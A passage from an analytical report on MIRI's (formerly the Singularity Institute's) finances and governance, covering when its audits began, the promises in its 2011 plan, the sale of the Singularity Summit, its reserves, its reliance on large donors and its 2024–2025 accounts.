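Gross revenue includes income other than donations, such as conference ticket sales. The law firm Adler & Colvin explains in *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004* that the Attorney General takes it to mean the total revenue on the charity's tax return. The institute reported $946,356 for 2011 and $1,633,946 for 2012, so Yudkowsky was correct that it wasn't yet required to have an audit.

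But the law sets only a minimum, which is no reason for a smaller charity to delay an audit, least of all a charity that has recently lost a fifth of its income to theft. In its strategic plan, the institute had also promised audited accounts, although the wording was somewhat ambiguous.

Yudkowsky added that the institute had recently passed an IRS audit. The audit presumably examined its tax affairs, so passing is mildly reassuring about the returns, but he didn't say which years it covered or what the examiner looked at.

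#### When the audits came

MIRI publishes an accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and an auditor's report for each year from 2016 to 2025. The reviews, though less thorough than audits, gave donors more than they had before.

The institute's revenue first passed $2 million in 2016, when it reached $2,358,852 according to ProPublica. So the audits began in the same year that California law would have required one. The institute also needed an audit committee once it crossed the $2 million threshold, according to the California Attorney General (2004).

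The timing suggests that the law, more than the theft or the strategic plan, determined when the institute paid for an audit. A donor who earmarked money for an audit in 2012 would have had to wait four years for it or let the money be spent on the bookkeeper instead. However, the institute continued to commission audits from 2022 to 2024, when its reported revenue was again below $2 million.

An audit probably wouldn't have prevented the theft, because auditors do their work after the year ends. The latest audit report in MIRI's *Financial Statements* covers 2025 and is dated 15 July 2026. On a similar schedule, an auditor would have finished the 2009 audit in mid-2010, more than six months after Willey found the missing money.

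According to the same report, an audit is less likely to detect fraud than honest error, because people who commit fraud may forge documents or work together. The auditors studied the institute's internal controls to plan their tests, but gave no opinion on how well the controls worked. Donors still can't tell from the audits whether one person could move a large sum alone.

An audit in an earlier year might still have helped. An auditor who asked who approved payments in 2008 could have pointed out that only one person did, and the prospect of someone checking the records might have deterred the contractor.

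### What became of the promises

In an appeal for donations in December 2012, the Singularity Institute said it had achieved most of the goals of its 2011 plan, but it didn't specify which ones were left. The table compares some of the promises in that plan, and in the schedule Muehlhauser published in July 2012, with later records.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Publish audited accounts | Reviews for 2012 to 2015, audits from 2016 |
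| Grow to five independent board members | Four unpaid directors in 2014, three in 2024 |
| Earn a better safe return on reserves | Investment income rose from $11 in 2011 to $22,876 in 2013 |
| Separate the rationality training by January 2013 | Done |
| Write up the open research problems by January 2013 | Not finished in December 2012 |
| Expand the Singularity Summit | Sold in December 2012 |

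Three of the four unpaid directors in 2014 had other ties to the institute, so they weren't necessarily independent of it. Vassar had run it until three years earlier. Edwin Evans and Kevin Fischer had helped provide the matching funds for the winter 2012–13 fundraiser, so the institute continued to recruit directors from among its donors. Evans was still on the board in 2024.

Writing for MIRI's newsletter in January 2013, Muehlhauser reviewed the plan's four priorities. He wrote that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, but added that this wasn't quite true because some had been delayed until 2013. He also called 2012 the best year yet for fundraising. The tax returns support this, showing that donations rose by about half, from $664,211 to $1,006,055.

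He also wrote that the institute had adopted best practices in management and accounting "throughout the organization." Six months earlier it had been interviewing bookkeepers. The review of the 2012 accounts suggests that the books improved, because an accountant needs reasonably orderly records to review, but "best practices" overstates the progress of a charity that had only just caught up.

#### The rationality training and the Summit

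By January 2013 CFAR was a separate charity that paid all its expenses from its own funds. Salamon had left the institute to run it, and it had held five workshops in 2012. Donors could now choose which of the two groups to support, and the institute no longer had to explain to people interested in AI why it taught reasoning skills. The groups stayed close, and Salamon joined the institute's board by 2015 and was still a director in 2024.

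The sale of the Summit was a bigger change, and the 2011 plan didn't mention it. According to Singularity University (2012), the deal also included the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would help produce the Summit in some later years. Neither side announced a price.

MIRI said that most of the money would go into a separate fund for researchers working on safe AI, so it wouldn't pay for daily operations. The announcement appeared in an appeal for operating funds, and the plan supported MIRI's case for more donations, but it was also a reasonable way to use a one-time payment.

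When the institute sold the Summit, it lost its only substantial source of earned income, which the announcements didn't discuss. Program income fell from $295,086 in 2012, or 18 percent of revenue, to $1,203 in 2013. The institute had simplified its work but become almost entirely dependent on donors and investments.

### Reserves and large donors

Reinhart suggested in 2011 that the institute save enough to cover a year's spending. It had done so by the end of 2013, and at the end of every year since, it has had enough for at least 14 months. The table's 2025 figures come from the audited accounts, and the others from ProPublica.

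| Year | Revenue | Spending | Reserves at year-end | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $0.95 million | $0.96 million | $0.43 million | 5 |
| 2012 | $1.63 million | $1.31 million | $0.75 million | 7 |
| 2013 | $1.72 million | $0.70 million | $1.78 million | 30 |
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million | 21 |
| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | 15 |
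| 2021 | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | 52 |
| 2024 | $1.53 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | 28 |
| 2025 | $4.58 million | $7.66 million | $12.37 million | 19 |

The jump in 2013 came only partly from selling the Summit. Without the $698,130 it reported from sales of assets in 2012 and 2013, the institute would still have had enough money for about 18 months.

A theft of $118,803 would have taken more than a fifth of the institute's budget in 2009. In 2025 the institute spent that much in under six days, so the same loss would now be a nuisance. The institute's greater wealth, rather than better checks, provides this limited protection, and a thief could also take more from a larger bank balance.

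Reinhart also wanted a broader base of donors, which the institute only partly achieved. MIRI counts thousands of donors since 2000 and lists twelve that have each given at least $500,000. The twelve include Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans, so the institute no longer depends on a single donor.

The institute depends heavily on luck in getting a few very large gifts. Donations came to $25.8 million in 2021, $1.6 million in 2022 and $0.6 million in 2024. The 2021 total was 42 percent of all donations the institute received from 2010 to 2024.

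Five of the twelve large donors invested in or developed cryptocurrencies, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Their fortunes tend to rise and fall together, so relying on them is riskier than relying on five donors who made their money in different industries. The institute has coped by saving most of the money from 2021 and spending it over the following years, much as it did on a far smaller scale with its 2007 surplus.

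The list also includes Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs and that Karnofsky went on to lead. He had advised donors in 2012 not to give to the institute, but Open Philanthropy later became one of its largest supporters. This is some evidence that he no longer saw the institute as a charity to avoid. However, a grant can have many reasons, and this one doesn't show what he thought of the institute's bookkeeping.

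### The newest return and accounts

The latest tax return, MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), covers 2024. An outside accounting firm prepared it, and the institute's chief financial officer signed it on 7 November 2025. The institute had 28 employees and spent $6,508,701, including about $3.2 million on research, $1.8 million on outreach and only $22,430 on fundraising.

Salaries have become a much larger share of the budget. According to ProPublica, wages and officers' pay made up 66 percent of spending in 2024, compared with 31 percent in 2010, when the institute was running a conference and housing visiting fellows. Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. His 2024 pay was more than six times the $95,550 that readers argued about in 2011, but it was about 9 percent of the budget, down from 18 percent.

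Revenue for the same year is $1,534,913 on the return and $2,065,433 in the audited accounts. The accounts include a $558,102 rise in the value of investments that the institute hadn't sold, which the return leaves out, and they subtract $27,580 in investment fees from revenue. These two items explain the difference, so it isn't an error like the ones Reinhart found.

The most recent records are the accounts for 2025, which the auditors concluded were fair in all material respects. The cash-flow statement has a small error, with "2024" in its heading above columns for 2025 and 2024. MIRI reported that spending on outreach had overtaken spending on research, at $3.8 million to $1.8 million, and that advertising had risen from $250 to $350,309.

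The institute also earned money again, receiving $377,593 from book sales and royalties and $243,975 from sharing its office. Together these made up about 14 percent of its revenue, close to the share the Summit used to provide. The book income may not have lasted, because books usually sell best when they are new.

Most of the reserves are now in shares, worth $9.3 million at the end of 2025. They helped produce $1.8 million of investment income that year, compared with $11 in 2011. The institute had promised a better safe return in its strategic plan, but it would lose about $2.8 million, or more than four months' spending, if share prices fell by 30 percent.

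Despite good investment returns that year, MIRI spent $3.1 million more than it took in. At that rate, its remaining $12.4 million would last about four years, or 19 months if all its income stopped. MIRI lists a new anonymous gift in 2026 of at least $500,000 from an Ethereum investor, and expects to publish its 2026 audit in late 2027.
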